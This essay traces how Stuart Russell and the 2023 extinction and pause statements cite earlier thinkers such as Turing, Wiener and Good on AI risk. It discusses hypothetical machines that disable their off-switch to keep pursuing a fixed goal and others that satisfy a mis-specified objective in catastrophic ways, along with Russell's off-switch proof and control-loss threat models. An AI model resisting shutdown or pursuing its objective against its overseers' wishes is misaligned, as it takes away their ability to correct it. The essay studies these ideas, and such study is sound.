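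Russell first presented the argument publicly in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to mostly retired people with no scientific training. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: we all die, we all live forever, we invent faster-than-light travel, a superior alien civilization visits us, or we invent superintelligent AI. He picked superintelligent AI because it could help us avoid the first and achieve the next two, if they are possible. He added that success in AI might also be the last event in human history. He asked his listeners to imagine how people would react to a message from aliens who planned to arrive in thirty to fifty years, and contrasted this with the feeble response to the prospect of superintelligent AI.

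That line went into the newspaper article the following April, and Russell dates his public commitment to the cause from then. "The last event" sounds a little like Good's "last invention", though Russell doesn't say he was adapting Good. Russell meant that there might be nobody left, whereas Good meant that machines would do the inventing from then on.

On a Q&A web page, Russell quotes Turing's 1951 broadcast and Good's sentence, including its condition that the machine be docile, but calls the early warnings "rather vague". That seems fair, since Turing didn't explain why machines would take control, and Good didn't explain why one might fail to be docile. A writer can cite a warning he finds vague to show that the worry is old, but he is unlikely to have got his own argument from it.

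### When Wiener's sentence arrived

Wiener had been more specific than Turing or Good about what would go wrong, but Russell was slow to cite him in print. The priorities paper of January 2015 does not mention him, though its robot vacuum cleaner example illustrates his point. About a year and a half later, in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a machine learns what a person wants while working with them. It opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose we put into a machine, which Russell may already have used in talks.

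The sentence appears on page 10 of *Human Compatible*. Russell introduces Wiener as "a legendary professor at MIT" who had just seen Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to beat its creator, and who then wrote "a prescient but little-known paper". Samuel replied in the same journal and rejected the argument, but Russell doesn't mention this there or in his longer discussion of Wiener in chapter 5.

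Russell keeps part of Wiener's condition. In his version, the advice applies to "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". Wiener wrote "efficiently interfere", but this hardly changes the meaning. The more important change is the ellipsis that follows, which omits Wiener's reason: the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to step in. Russell then discusses only the machine's purpose.

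One could object that this turns advice about fast machines into advice about all machines. Russell gives a good answer much later, in chapter 5, without mentioning Wiener. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a fixed goal will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If he is right, Wiener's condition always holds for the machines that worry Russell most, however slowly they act. The condition still matters for less capable machines, since people may be able to notice a bad purpose and correct it.

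### Why Wiener fitted the argument

Russell blames the danger on the way engineers define success. Under what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and people supply the objectives. He finds the same model outside AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise utility, and statisticians minimise expected loss.

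Wiener's phrase "the purpose put into the machine" describes this arrangement almost word for word, and Russell says it is exactly the objective that machines optimise in the standard model. Wiener suited Russell's argument better than Turing's broadcasts or Good's 1965 paper because he located the fault in the instructions. Turing expected machines to outstrip us, and Good explained how they might get so far ahead, but one could accept everything they said and still think the ordinary way of building AI is fine. Wiener was also a good choice because he founded cybernetics, and control theory is one of the fields Russell is criticising.

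Wiener's argument also applies to machines that aren't very clever, which lets Russell use a present-day example. Social media algorithms choose what to show people so as to maximise clicks. Russell argues that they can do this by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their tastes are more predictable and they are easier to serve. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He says the consequences include a resurgence of fascism and perhaps the end of NATO.

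He supports this large claim with an argument about incentives but no measurements. In an endnote he concedes that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have this effect unless the company tests variants of it on its users, as is common in online marketing. He thinks algorithms that learn from the history of their interactions with each user will have it. The example still illustrates Wiener's point, because it requires neither a superintelligence nor any intent to harm.

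Russell wants to replace the standard model with machines that pursue *our* objectives and are uncertain what those are. He works this out in assistance games, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In one of these games, a person named Harriet values a paperclip at *p* dollars and a staple at 1 − *p*, but a robot named Robbie doesn't know *p*. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

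If Harriet makes two paperclips and Robbie responds by making 90 more, she ends up with goods worth 92*p*. If she makes one of each and Robbie makes 50 of each, she gets $51 worth whatever *p* is. She should therefore make two paperclips only when 92*p* is more than $51, which means *p* is above about 55.4 cents. Similarly, she should make two staples when *p* is below about 44.6 cents, and one of each in between. A Harriet who slightly prefers paperclips will still make a staple, because her choice also teaches Robbie roughly what she wants without anyone having put a purpose into him.

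The same uncertainty gives Robbie a reason to let Harriet switch him off. Say he is considering an action worth *u* to her, where *u* may be negative, and P(*u*) describes how likely he thinks each value is. If he simply acts, the expected result is

EU(act) = ∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u*, taken over all values of *u*.

If he waits for Harriet, she lets him go ahead when *u* is positive and switches him off when it is negative, so the expected result is

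EU(wait) = ∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u*, taken only over positive values of *u*.

Waiting removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so it is never worse than acting. If Robbie thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. The two are equal only if Robbie is already certain that Harriet won't object. A machine with a fixed objective is in that position, so it gains nothing from leaving the switch alone.

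The proof assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and never presses the switch by mistake. Russell discusses how far real people fall short of this in a chapter called "Complications: Us".

In his endnotes, Russell also cites his own 1998 paper on learning a machine's objective from observed behaviour, and traces a related technique to work by the economist Thomas Sargent in 1978. Russell was therefore working on how to infer objectives fifteen years before he spoke at Dulwich. Wiener probably gave him an excellent statement of a problem he had already partly solved.

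Russell also makes Wiener's claim stronger than it was. He writes that by 1960 Wiener had identified "the impossibility of defining true human purposes correctly and completely". But in the sentence Russell quotes, Wiener asks us to be quite sure that we have the purpose right, which suggests he thought this was possible. Wiener wanted people to check the purpose more carefully, whereas Russell thinks they shouldn't put a fixed purpose into the machine at all. By the fourth edition of the textbook (2020), he and Norvig were criticizing the use of fixed purposes in the first chapter.

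### Five precursors and three problems

In Chapter 5 of *Human Compatible*, "Overly Intelligent AI", Russell cites five precursors and divides them among three problems.

| Precursor | Texts Russell uses | Problem | What the precursor contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Thornton | An article of 1847 | Gorilla problem | Perhaps the first speculation of this kind |
| Samuel Butler | *Erewhon* (1872) | Gorilla problem | The loss of control, and a ban on machines |
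| Alan Turing | Two talks of 1951 | Gorilla problem | Machines taking control, and the power switch |
| Norbert Wiener | Books of 1950 and 1964, article of 1960 | King Midas problem | The wrong purpose |
| I. J. Good | Paper of 1965 | Intelligence explosion | Machines that improve machines |

The gorilla problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell named it after gorillas, who share ancestors with us and now have no future beyond what we allow them. Bostrom had made the same comparison in the preface to *Superintelligence*. Russell cites Bostrom elsewhere but gives no source for the gorilla comparison, so he may have thought of it himself or considered it too widely used to need a source.

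Thornton is the new name here. He edited a religious journal, the *Primitive Expounder*, and was complaining about mechanical calculators when he asked whether such machines, once perfected, might learn to repair themselves and go on to produce "ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". His article predates Butler's letter, the start of Muehlhauser's timeline, by sixteen years, and his self-repairing machine is closer to Good's idea than most of what Butler wrote.

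In the text, Russell calls Thornton's passage "perhaps the first speculation concerning existential risk from computing devices", and in the endnote he calls the article "the earliest known article on existential risk from AI". Both descriptions are generous, because in the lines Russell quotes, Thornton worries that minds will make themselves unnecessary but doesn't say that anyone will die. Russell admits that the article remained obscure, so citing it shows only how old the idea is, not that Thornton influenced Turing or Russell.

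Russell treats Butler better than most people who cite him. He gives both sides of the argument in *Erewhon*, including the reply that machines are only extra limbs, and remarks that Butler "appears to be of two minds". The people of Erewhon destroyed their machines, and Russell takes this as a real proposal to ban research on general-purpose AI, which he rejects. He argues that the economic value of human-level AI would be too great for governments and companies to give up, and that a ban would be hard to write because progress consists largely of mathematics on whiteboards and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid.

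Russell is less careful with Turing. He quotes the end of the Manchester talk in full, including the mention of *Erewhon* that Muehlhauser had cut. He also quotes the BBC talk on the humbling of the species, the "new danger" and the anxiety, marking his cuts with ellipses. But he leaves out much the same words as Wilks did, which again makes Turing seem to expect trouble fairly soon.

Turing mentions turning off the power in a remark about feeling humbled, before he mentions any danger, and he does not propose it as a solution. Russell writes that it was Turing's response to the danger, and a few pages later calls it "the solution suggested by Alan Turing". Russell attributes the proposal to Turing so that he can explain why it may fail.

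Russell's explanation, which he sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", is among the best-known passages in the book. A machine told to fetch the coffee will recognize that it can't do so if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct to survive.

Russell credits Wiener with the King Midas problem, in which a machine causes harm by achieving exactly the objective it was given, because that objective was wrong. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved. Russell updates the story with a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the medical trials. Another machine stops the oceans from acidifying with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In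 both cases the objective leaves out something people care about, and the machine pushes that thing to an extreme.

Russell adds a passage from Wiener's *God and Golem* (1964) that other authors seldom quote. Wiener thought that a partial view of human purposes had done relatively little harm in the past only because our machines were too weak to carry it out, and that "human impotence has shielded us" from the full effect of human folly. This passage may be more useful to Russell than the famous sentence, because it explains why a problem as old as Midas should be urgent now.

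In an endnote, Russell also points out a resemblance between the front cover of Wiener's 1950 book and FLI's motto. The cover said that mechanical brains could destroy human values or let us realise them "as never before". The motto says that technology lets life flourish "like never before" or destroy itself. Russell calls the two remarkably similar but sensibly draws no conclusion from this, since publishers usually write the words on a cover, and anyone promoting a book or a cause about technology might well hit on the same contrast.

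Russell discusses Good last and quotes him more fully than Vinge, Bostrom, Tegmark or MIRI did. He includes the 1965 paper's opening sentence about survival, which he attributes to alarm about the Cold War. He also keeps the condition about docility and the remark about science fiction, and complains that people usually leave out "the caveats at the end". Russell says that Good, like Butler, Turing and Wiener before him, "worries about losing control". This slightly overstates Good's concern, which appears in a subordinate clause of a paper that recommends building an ultraintelligent machine.

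In the 2014 newspaper article, Russell and his co-authors wrote that Good "realised" machines could keep improving themselves. By 2019 Russell was more cautious. He finds the argument plausible but thinks nobody can prove that an intelligence explosion must occur, and he points out that each improvement might be harder than the last. An endnote gives the example of a machine that makes itself 16 per cent more intelligent, then 8 per cent, then 4 per cent, and so on, and never gets beyond about 36 per cent above where it started.

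This caution does little to weaken Russell's argument, because the King Midas problem doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. An explosion would only leave people less time to solve it. In 2014, Good was the only precursor named for the idea that machines could redesign themselves, and Vinge was credited with the word "singularity". *Human Compatible* (2019) associates Good with the third of three problems and doesn't list Vinge in its index.

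The index does place Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky together on one page, 153, along with Hawking, Musk and Gates. There Russell addresses the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites. A list of famous names is the right sort of evidence here, because the charge is about who the worried people are, and it is hard to call Turing, who invented the theory of the computer, an enemy of machines. The list is not evidence that the worry is correct.

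### Who is only in the notes

Russell's index covers the main text but not the endnotes, so it is a quick way to see whom he named to general readers.

| Name | References in the index | In the endnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | 11, many on the theory of computing | Cited for his papers and talks |
| Bostrom | 8 | Cited for several works |
| Wiener | 4 | Cited for his two books and the 1960 article |
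| Good | 3 | Cited for the 1965 paper |
| Yudkowsky | 0 | At least three notes |
| Omohundro | 0 | Cited for the idea of instrumental goals |
| Muehlhauser | 0 | Cited on the effect of Good's paragraph |
| MIRI | 0 | Several technical reports |

Russell gives these people real credit in the notes. An instrumental goal is one that is useful for almost any other goal, as staying switched on is for fetching coffee. Russell writes that the notion "is due to Stephen Omohundro". A reader who skips the notes will probably think the coffee argument is Russell's own. Bostrom similarly cited Omohundro in *Superintelligence* but left him out of the index.

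Russell's first principle is that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. In a note, he says that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition "has the same general flavor", and that Yudkowsky had also warned in 2004 against building a short list of moral principles directly into a machine. Yudkowsky, whom Russell had read, thus wrote versions of two of the book's important ideas fifteen years earlier. Russell acknowledges a resemblance but not a debt, and he might have reached both ideas through his own work on inferring objectives, so the note doesn't prove influence. But the evidence that Yudkowsky influenced Russell's remedy is at least as good as the evidence that Wiener did, though only Wiener appears in the main text.

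The 2023 reissue of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which has a new afterword, carries an endorsement from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award. Pearl says the book made him "a convert to Russell's concerns", and contrasts Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Endorsements are partly favours, but Pearl says that this particular book changed his mind, and nobody says that about Turing's broadcasts. Russell clearly stood to gain from looking like a member of the profession, but this doesn't show that he was hiding the outsiders.

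Two facts count against the suspicion, however. First, Russell discusses Bostrom throughout, and his main text quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's recollection that around 2007 people dismissed AI risk as the concern of "random Internet crackpots". Second, Hadfield-Menell, first author on the paper behind Russell's own method, has no entry in the index either, though Russell thanks him in the acknowledgments and cites him in the notes. Russell probably kept all technical credits out of the text because the book was for a popular audience, but still named famous thinkers who had died. General readers therefore remember the names of the people who did the least to shape the book.

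In an endnote, Russell illustrates the effect Good's argument can have on a reader by quoting Muehlhauser, who wrote that "Good's paragraph ran over me like a train." This is a rarer kind of evidence, an author's own statement that an old text moved him. Muehlhauser compiled the 2012 timeline and ran the Singularity Institute, so Good directly influenced at least one important person in the field. The quotation doesn't show that Good influenced Russell, who makes no such statement about himself. Muehlhauser was also describing the 1965 paragraph, which people had been quoting since Vinge, so he encountered it because others had kept it in circulation.

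The acknowledgments add one more name. Russell thanks his literary agent, John Brockman, "who encouraged me to write something".

### Possible Minds and Pinker's objection

Brockman was also an editor, and in 2019 he published *Possible Minds*, a collection of twenty-five essays on AI built around Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). The contributors included Tegmark, Wilczek, Tallinn, George Dyson and Russell, whose chapter is titled "The Purpose Put into the Machine". Russell had already been quoting the Wiener sentence that title comes from for at least three years. But Brockman encouraged one book in which Wiener has the leading part and edited another in which he is the subject, and together the two books did a good deal to establish Wiener's reputation as a founder of AI safety.

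Not every contributor accepted this. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, praises Wiener for explaining purpose in terms of feedback, in which a system compares its state with its goal and corrects itself. Wiener extended this to society, which he thought was healthy when information from its members flowed back to those who govern, and sick when control was imposed from the top. According to Pinker, Wiener spent most of his moral energy in both editions denouncing communism, fascism, McCarthyism, militarism and authoritarian religion, and warned about technology only "here and there".

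Pinker thinks the two themes conflict. If open societies can correct their mistakes, they can also correct their machines, and people who predict disaster underrate the laws, norms and institutions that help prevent it. He gives surveillance as an example. Governments jailed and executed dissenters when people still wrote with quills, and today the countries with the most advanced technology tend to have the most freedom. He adds that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century because engineers and governments learned from past accidents.

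For the 1950 book, this is a useful correction. Someone who knew Wiener only from *Human Compatible* would learn that he feared overconfident engineers but not that he feared Senator McCarthy. If Wiener's main cause was an open society, calling him a prophet of AI risk treats a side interest as his main one.

But the objection applies to Brockman's collection much more than to Russell's book. Russell takes only a cover blurb and a general theme from *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He says that Wiener "gradually refined his ideas over time", and bases his case on the 1960 article and the 1964 book, which Pinker's count leaves out. The article is mainly about machines that follow orders too literally and too fast. The subject wasn't entirely new to Wiener, since he had used the monkey's paw in the 1949 newspaper essay that nobody printed.

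Wiener's political fears are also hard to separate from his technical ones. Pinker himself quotes the 1950 edition on a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on a machine for governing, and one of Wiener's examples in 1960 was a machine that trains for nuclear war. Wiener seems to have feared bad rulers as well as bad instructions, and to have thought that powerful machines would make both worse.

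Pinker grants that Wiener foresaw the King Midas problem, now called the value-alignment problem, but argues that the fear is self-refuting. He says it assumes engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant. He writes that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", and so is working out what a speaker intends.

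The best reply to the second half of this comes from Pinker's own essay. A page earlier he dismisses the idea that clever machines would want to conquer us, on the ground that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine could understand what we meant and still pursue what we told it to, because understanding our wishes wouldn't make it share them. Russell's coffee machine makes no blunder, because it knows that its owner would like to be able to switch it off but has an objective that gives this no weight. Pinker can't rely on the difference between intelligence and goals to dismiss the fear of conquest and then ignore that difference to answer Wiener.

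Pinker's point about testing is stronger. Engineers test things, and the fault in Wiener's bottle factory would probably have shown up long before its owner went bankrupt. Russell answers that with a superintelligent system that can affect the whole world there are "no simulators and no do-overs", so the method that made cars and factories safer, counting accidents and fixing their causes, might not be available. He also remarks in an endnote that Pinker expects a culture of safety to solve the control problem "without ever mentioning it". That is a little unkind, but factories became safer partly because people complained about the dangers, as Wiener did in 1960.

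## The extinction statements of 2023 and the lists published around them since

In *Human Compatible*, Russell named five people who had worried about thinking machines long before he did. The two best-known public warnings about AI came four years later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in California, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. Neither text mentions Turing, Wiener or Good, but those names appear in texts that people close to the two organisations wrote shortly before and after.

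### The statement of 30 May 2023

CAIS's Statement on AI Risk says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". At 22 words, it is too short to include any history. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree on it.

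CAIS might even have lost some signatures by mentioning Good, because anyone who cites him brings in his argument as well as his reputation. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who both signed, had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the idea Good is usually cited for. They could sign a sentence about extinction without deciding whether machines will redesign themselves. How they would have reacted to a mention of Good is only a guess.

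The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war partly replaces a list of precursors. Writers list precursors to show readers that serious people have worried about AI for a long time. CAIS instead told readers that AI belongs with dangers that governments already employ people to deal with. Neither approach indicates how likely the danger is, and CAIS relied on its signatories for that.

More than a hundred professors of AI signed the statement, as did leading figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The most prominent scientists to sign were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning and the two most-cited computer scientists. Both had won the Turing Award, but the statement did not mention Turing himself. Several people from the earlier campaigns also signed, including Russell, Tegmark, Tallinn, Rees and Chalmers.

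CAIS said in an accompanying text that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks, and that it hoped to make this easier. Naming living people suits that purpose much better than naming dead ones, because a researcher who is afraid of looking foolish will probably take more comfort from seeing Hinton on the list than from learning that Turing gave a radio talk in 1951. FLI seems to have reasoned the same way in 2015, when it put AI researchers at the top of its list of signatories.

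Politicians responded to the living signatories too. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on types of AI risk dated 16 June, quotes a remark from a White House news conference that President Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the week after the statement came out: "the pioneers of artificial intelligence warned us about the scale of the challenge". The pioneers were presumably Hinton, Bengio and their fellow signatories. Bostrom had complained in 2014 that the pioneers of AI paid "no lip service" to safety, but he meant the generation of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. By 2023 the word could refer to living researchers who were worried about AI, so nobody needed to go back to Turing to cite a founder who had issued a warning.

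Living witnesses may have something to gain from their warnings. Some critics suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or of hoping for regulations that would suit their own companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of present-day AI, objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". A list of precursors such as Turing and Wiener would have weakened this charge a little by showing that people with no shares in an AI company had the same fear. It would not have addressed the objection that talk of extinction was a distraction from harms AI was already doing.

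### What FLI cited in the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March, is longer and cites its sources in notes. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It began with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and its first note listed twelve works as the research behind that claim. Another note cited two papers on GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

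| Year FLI gives | Works in the two notes |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (first published in 2014) |
| 2017 | Tegmark, *Life 3.0* |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | Christian, *The Alignment Problem* |
| 2021 | Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models; Weidinger and colleagues on the same subject |
| 2022 | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on near-term AI as a risk factor; Carlsmith on power-seeking AI; Cohen and colleagues on agents that interfere with their own rewards; Hendrycks and Mazeika on analysing extreme risks; Ngo on alignment and deep learning |
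| 2023 | Eloundou and colleagues on jobs; Bubeck and colleagues on GPT-4; OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 |

The oldest of the fourteen is *Superintelligence*, which was nine years old. The absence of older works makes sense, because the note supports FLI's claim that research had shown something about AI systems. Turing's broadcasts reported no research, and Good's 1965 paper is a theory about neurons with a few pages of speculation at the front. Good's paper would have looked odd next to a study of how language models might affect the labour market.

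Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell all discuss precursors in the books FLI cited, though, so anyone who followed up the first note would soon find Good's ultraintelligent machine. By 2023 FLI could leave the history to these books, one of which was by its own president, Tegmark.

In the main text, FLI cited OpenAI and the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of one of FLI's own earlier conferences. It quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power, and replied that this point had come. This is a more effective use of a source than in most precursor lists, because FLI was holding a company to its own words and the company could respond.

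FLI did use history elsewhere in the letter, arguing that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. Its examples were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. The 2015 priorities paper cited Rutherford and Woolley, two eminent men who had been too sure that something was impossible. Those cases supported its call for research by showing that doubters can be wrong. Because FLI was calling for a pause in 2023, it needed examples of earlier pauses, which Turing, Wiener and Good didn't provide. FLI doesn't say how long any of the pauses lasted or who enforced them, so the examples show only that the idea has some precedent.

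Some of the researchers FLI cited objected. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one critic said AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make serious risks worse, and complained that other important risks don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". Tegmark replied, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said it didn't mean they endorsed the letter, or that FLI endorsed everything they thought. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, who was also cited, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely but devastating events.

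Tegmark's rule is a good one, and it works for precursors too. If we take his broadcasts at face value, Turing would probably have endorsed a sentence saying that machines may one day take control. Wiener would have endorsed one saying that it is dangerous to give the wrong purpose to a machine that acts too fast for us to stop it. In 1965 Good would have endorsed a sentence saying that machines will design better machines, and rejected one saying that we should put off building them. An author runs less risk by stretching what Good meant than what a living researcher meant, because a living researcher can complain to a news agency such as Reuters.

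The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* also drew authority from living people, again through a list of signatories. They included John Hopfield, a Princeton physicist who invented a kind of neural network; Tom Gruber, who led the team that designed Apple's assistant Siri; and Tegmark and Tallinn.

### The competition to find arguments

CAIS had already looked into which arguments might persuade people. In the spring of 2022, *[$20K in Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 for paragraphs, and for statements of 25 words or fewer, that argued for the importance of AI safety. The organisers wanted material for policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers, and planned to test the best entries on each audience. They thought it "essential that we convince relevant stakeholders sooner rather than later". Entries didn't have to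 be original if the entrant gave the source, but they "must not be misleading".

That August, the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* gave the contest's results and called it "our previously-announced" competition, so CAIS clearly ran it. A user called Dan H, evidently Hendrycks, posted both announcements on Less Wrong. The money came from the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The competition closed on 27 May 2022, almost exactly a year before CAIS published its statement on extinction.

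The organisers openly suggested that entrants quote respected intellectuals to persuade readers, and gave a line by the astronomer Carl Sagan as an example. They marked a sample entry about humans controlling the fate of gorillas because we are smarter than they are as "based on Russell". Bostrom had used the same comparison in the preface to *Superintelligence*, five years before Russell's *Human Compatible* came out. Modern authors can lose credit this way, as older ones can, since people usually name the book where they last saw an idea.

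One entrant submitted a paragraph about Good and labelled it suitable for policymakers and technology executives. It introduces him as a British mathematician "who worked with Alan Turing on Allied code-breaking during World War II". It then quotes the 1965 passage, including the condition that the machine be docile and the remark about science fiction. The quotation is fuller than the one in MIRI's FAQ. Like nearly everyone else, the entrant left out Good's opening sentence about survival, which a policymaker might have taken as a reason to build the machine quickly. The entrant also dated the paper to 1966, as Critch and Russell did a year later.

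The label suggests why the entrant cited Good. Bostrom and Tegmark had also introduced him by mentioning his war work, but in books, where the detail can pass as background. The entrant was writing for a government official with a minute to spare, and mentioned the codebreaking before Good's idea. The entrant didn't recommend the paragraph for machine learning researchers, perhaps because they would care less about Bletchley Park. An accompanying note advised anyone who found the entry too long to stop after the quotation.

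The weakest part comes next. The entrant wrote that Good had worried about whether we could control the machine, and that "History has proven him right", because far more people now take the concern seriously. The entrant cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field had regarded artificial general intelligence as "lunatic fringe" and would roll their eyes and walk away. But nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2022, so events couldn't yet have shown whether people can control one. The fact that more people share Good's worry doesn't make it correct. Legg was also talking about whether such a machine is possible, and people can believe that it is without fearing it.

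CAIS used the same quotation from Legg when it announced the results, but it treated AI safety as a separate subject, hoping that fewer people would roll their eyes at that, *too*. In a note, CAIS said that the quotation came from one of the winning entries. This may have been the paragraph about Good, but CAIS printed a slightly longer version of the quotation, and another entrant could have used the same remark. If it was the same entry, CAIS quoted Legg in its announcement but left out Good.

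Entrants quoted plenty of more recent people, including Bostrom, Hawking and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. They also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need not hate you to find another use for your atoms, which someone adapted into a comparison with ants and property developers. Somebody submitted Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, the example Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used in 2015. Good was one of several people quoted in the thread who had supplied the community's arguments.

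CAIS received more than 800 entries and published about a tenth of them, after 29 volunteers had made a first selection and its own staff had checked the facts. It hoped that other people would use the collection in their own writing. On the Alignment Forum, one commenter complained that CAIS was paying for arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", and only for arguments on one side. The rule against misleading entries addresses only part of this complaint, because true sentences can still mislead people. Good did work with Turing, and he did write the passage, but a policymaker who read only that paragraph would still think that a wartime codebreaker had given the government a warning, when he had recommended building the machine.

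### The history in Critch and Russell's paper

*TASRA*, which Andrew Critch wrote with Russell, his colleague at Berkeley, classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. The paper opens by citing the CAIS statement, Biden and Sunak, a speech by Xi Jinping and several sets of government rules. The precursors come a few pages later, under the heading "Related work and historical context". The CAIS statement, then only two and a half weeks old, was better evidence than the precursors that the subject was respectable.

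In a short historical paragraph, they write that the risk was "first recognized in fiction", by authors such as Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. They then cite warnings from "computer scientists such as" Turing, in his two talks of 1951, and Wiener, in his 1960 article. They say Wiener blamed the difficulty of making sure that the purpose put into a machine matches what people actually prefer. Last, they credit Good with pointing out the "additional threat" of rapid self-improvement leading to a loss of control.

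Russell had covered most of this in *Human Compatible* (2019), and some of the changes since then are odd. There he described Richard Thornton's 1847 article as the earliest known on existential risk from AI. Critch and Russell's 2023 history omits Thornton and begins sixteen years later with Butler. They cite Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", a satirical letter to a newspaper that is hardly fiction in the sense that Čapek's play is. Russell had previously used Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which would have fitted the description.

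The list looks like a combination of two older ones. Turing's two talks, Wiener's article and Good's paper are in chapter 5 of *Human Compatible*. Butler's letter and Čapek's play are the first two entries in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline. Both works are famous enough that Critch and Russell could have chosen them without seeing the timeline, so the overlap doesn't show that they used it. But the combination would be natural if Russell drew on his own reading and Critch knew what people around MIRI had been reading.

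The shortening affects Good most. Russell quoted him at length in 2019, including his caveats. The 2023 paper gives him half a sentence, mentioning only that he drew attention to a threat. It omits that he wanted the machine built and hoped it would tell us how to control it. Russell knew this better than almost anyone who has cited Good, so ignorance can't explain the omission. The paper covers 160 years of history in one paragraph, which leaves no room for both of Good's views.

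Critch and Russell also describe Wiener in their own vocabulary, changing his "the purpose which we really desire" to a purpose "aligned with actual human preferences". Preferences are central to Russell's own proposal for safe machines. Wiener's advice was for machines we can't interfere with once they have started. Russell kept part of that condition in 2019, but he and Critch omit all of it.

In a separate paragraph on more recent people, Critch and Russell cite Bill Hibbard (2001), Yudkowsky (2008), Barrat (2013), Bostrom (2014) and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) for work in this century on existential risk from superintelligent machines. They then name some technical research on alignment, including a report from MIRI, Russell's own work and a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later became the head of Anthropic. This is better than *Human Compatible*, which mentions Yudkowsky only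 in the endnotes. Here he is cited in the main text, though only in brackets and as "Yudkowsky et al.", which is an error if the citation is to the chapter he wrote alone.

The paper omits Vinge, although Russell and Norvig had quoted him in their textbook. His 1993 warning is closer to the modern fear than anything in the works by Wiener and Good that the paper cites. The paper's history jumps from Good in 1966 to Hibbard in 2001, so a reader would think that nobody had much to say in between.

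Critch and Russell don't claim that any of the earlier figures influenced them, and Critch's career suggests a more recent influence. Their references include a 2016 MIRI report on alignment that Critch wrote with Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire. Critch therefore knew Yudkowsky as a co-author and saw his work as something to build on. Such contact could have first made Critch worry about AI, though it doesn't prove that Yudkowsky did so. There is no comparable evidence for Butler or Wiener.

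### Butler and Wiener would have fitted the argument better

Critch and Russell mainly argue that people have concentrated too much on a single machine with bad goals. They sort harms with five questions about a technology's creators. If no single group is mainly accountable for the technology, the harm comes from what they call diffusion of responsibility. If one group is accountable but didn't expect the technology to have a major impact on society, the effects are "bigger than expected", as when something leaks from a laboratory. If it expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, the technology is "worse than expected". Creators who saw the risk but didn't intend any harm are guilty of "willful indifference". If they did intend harm, the last question is whether they were acting for a state or were criminals.

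The questions cover every case, but the paper acknowledges that this alone is no great achievement. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. The scheme is useful only if it reveals risks that people have overlooked. The paper spends the most time on the first type of risk, where nobody in particular is to blame.

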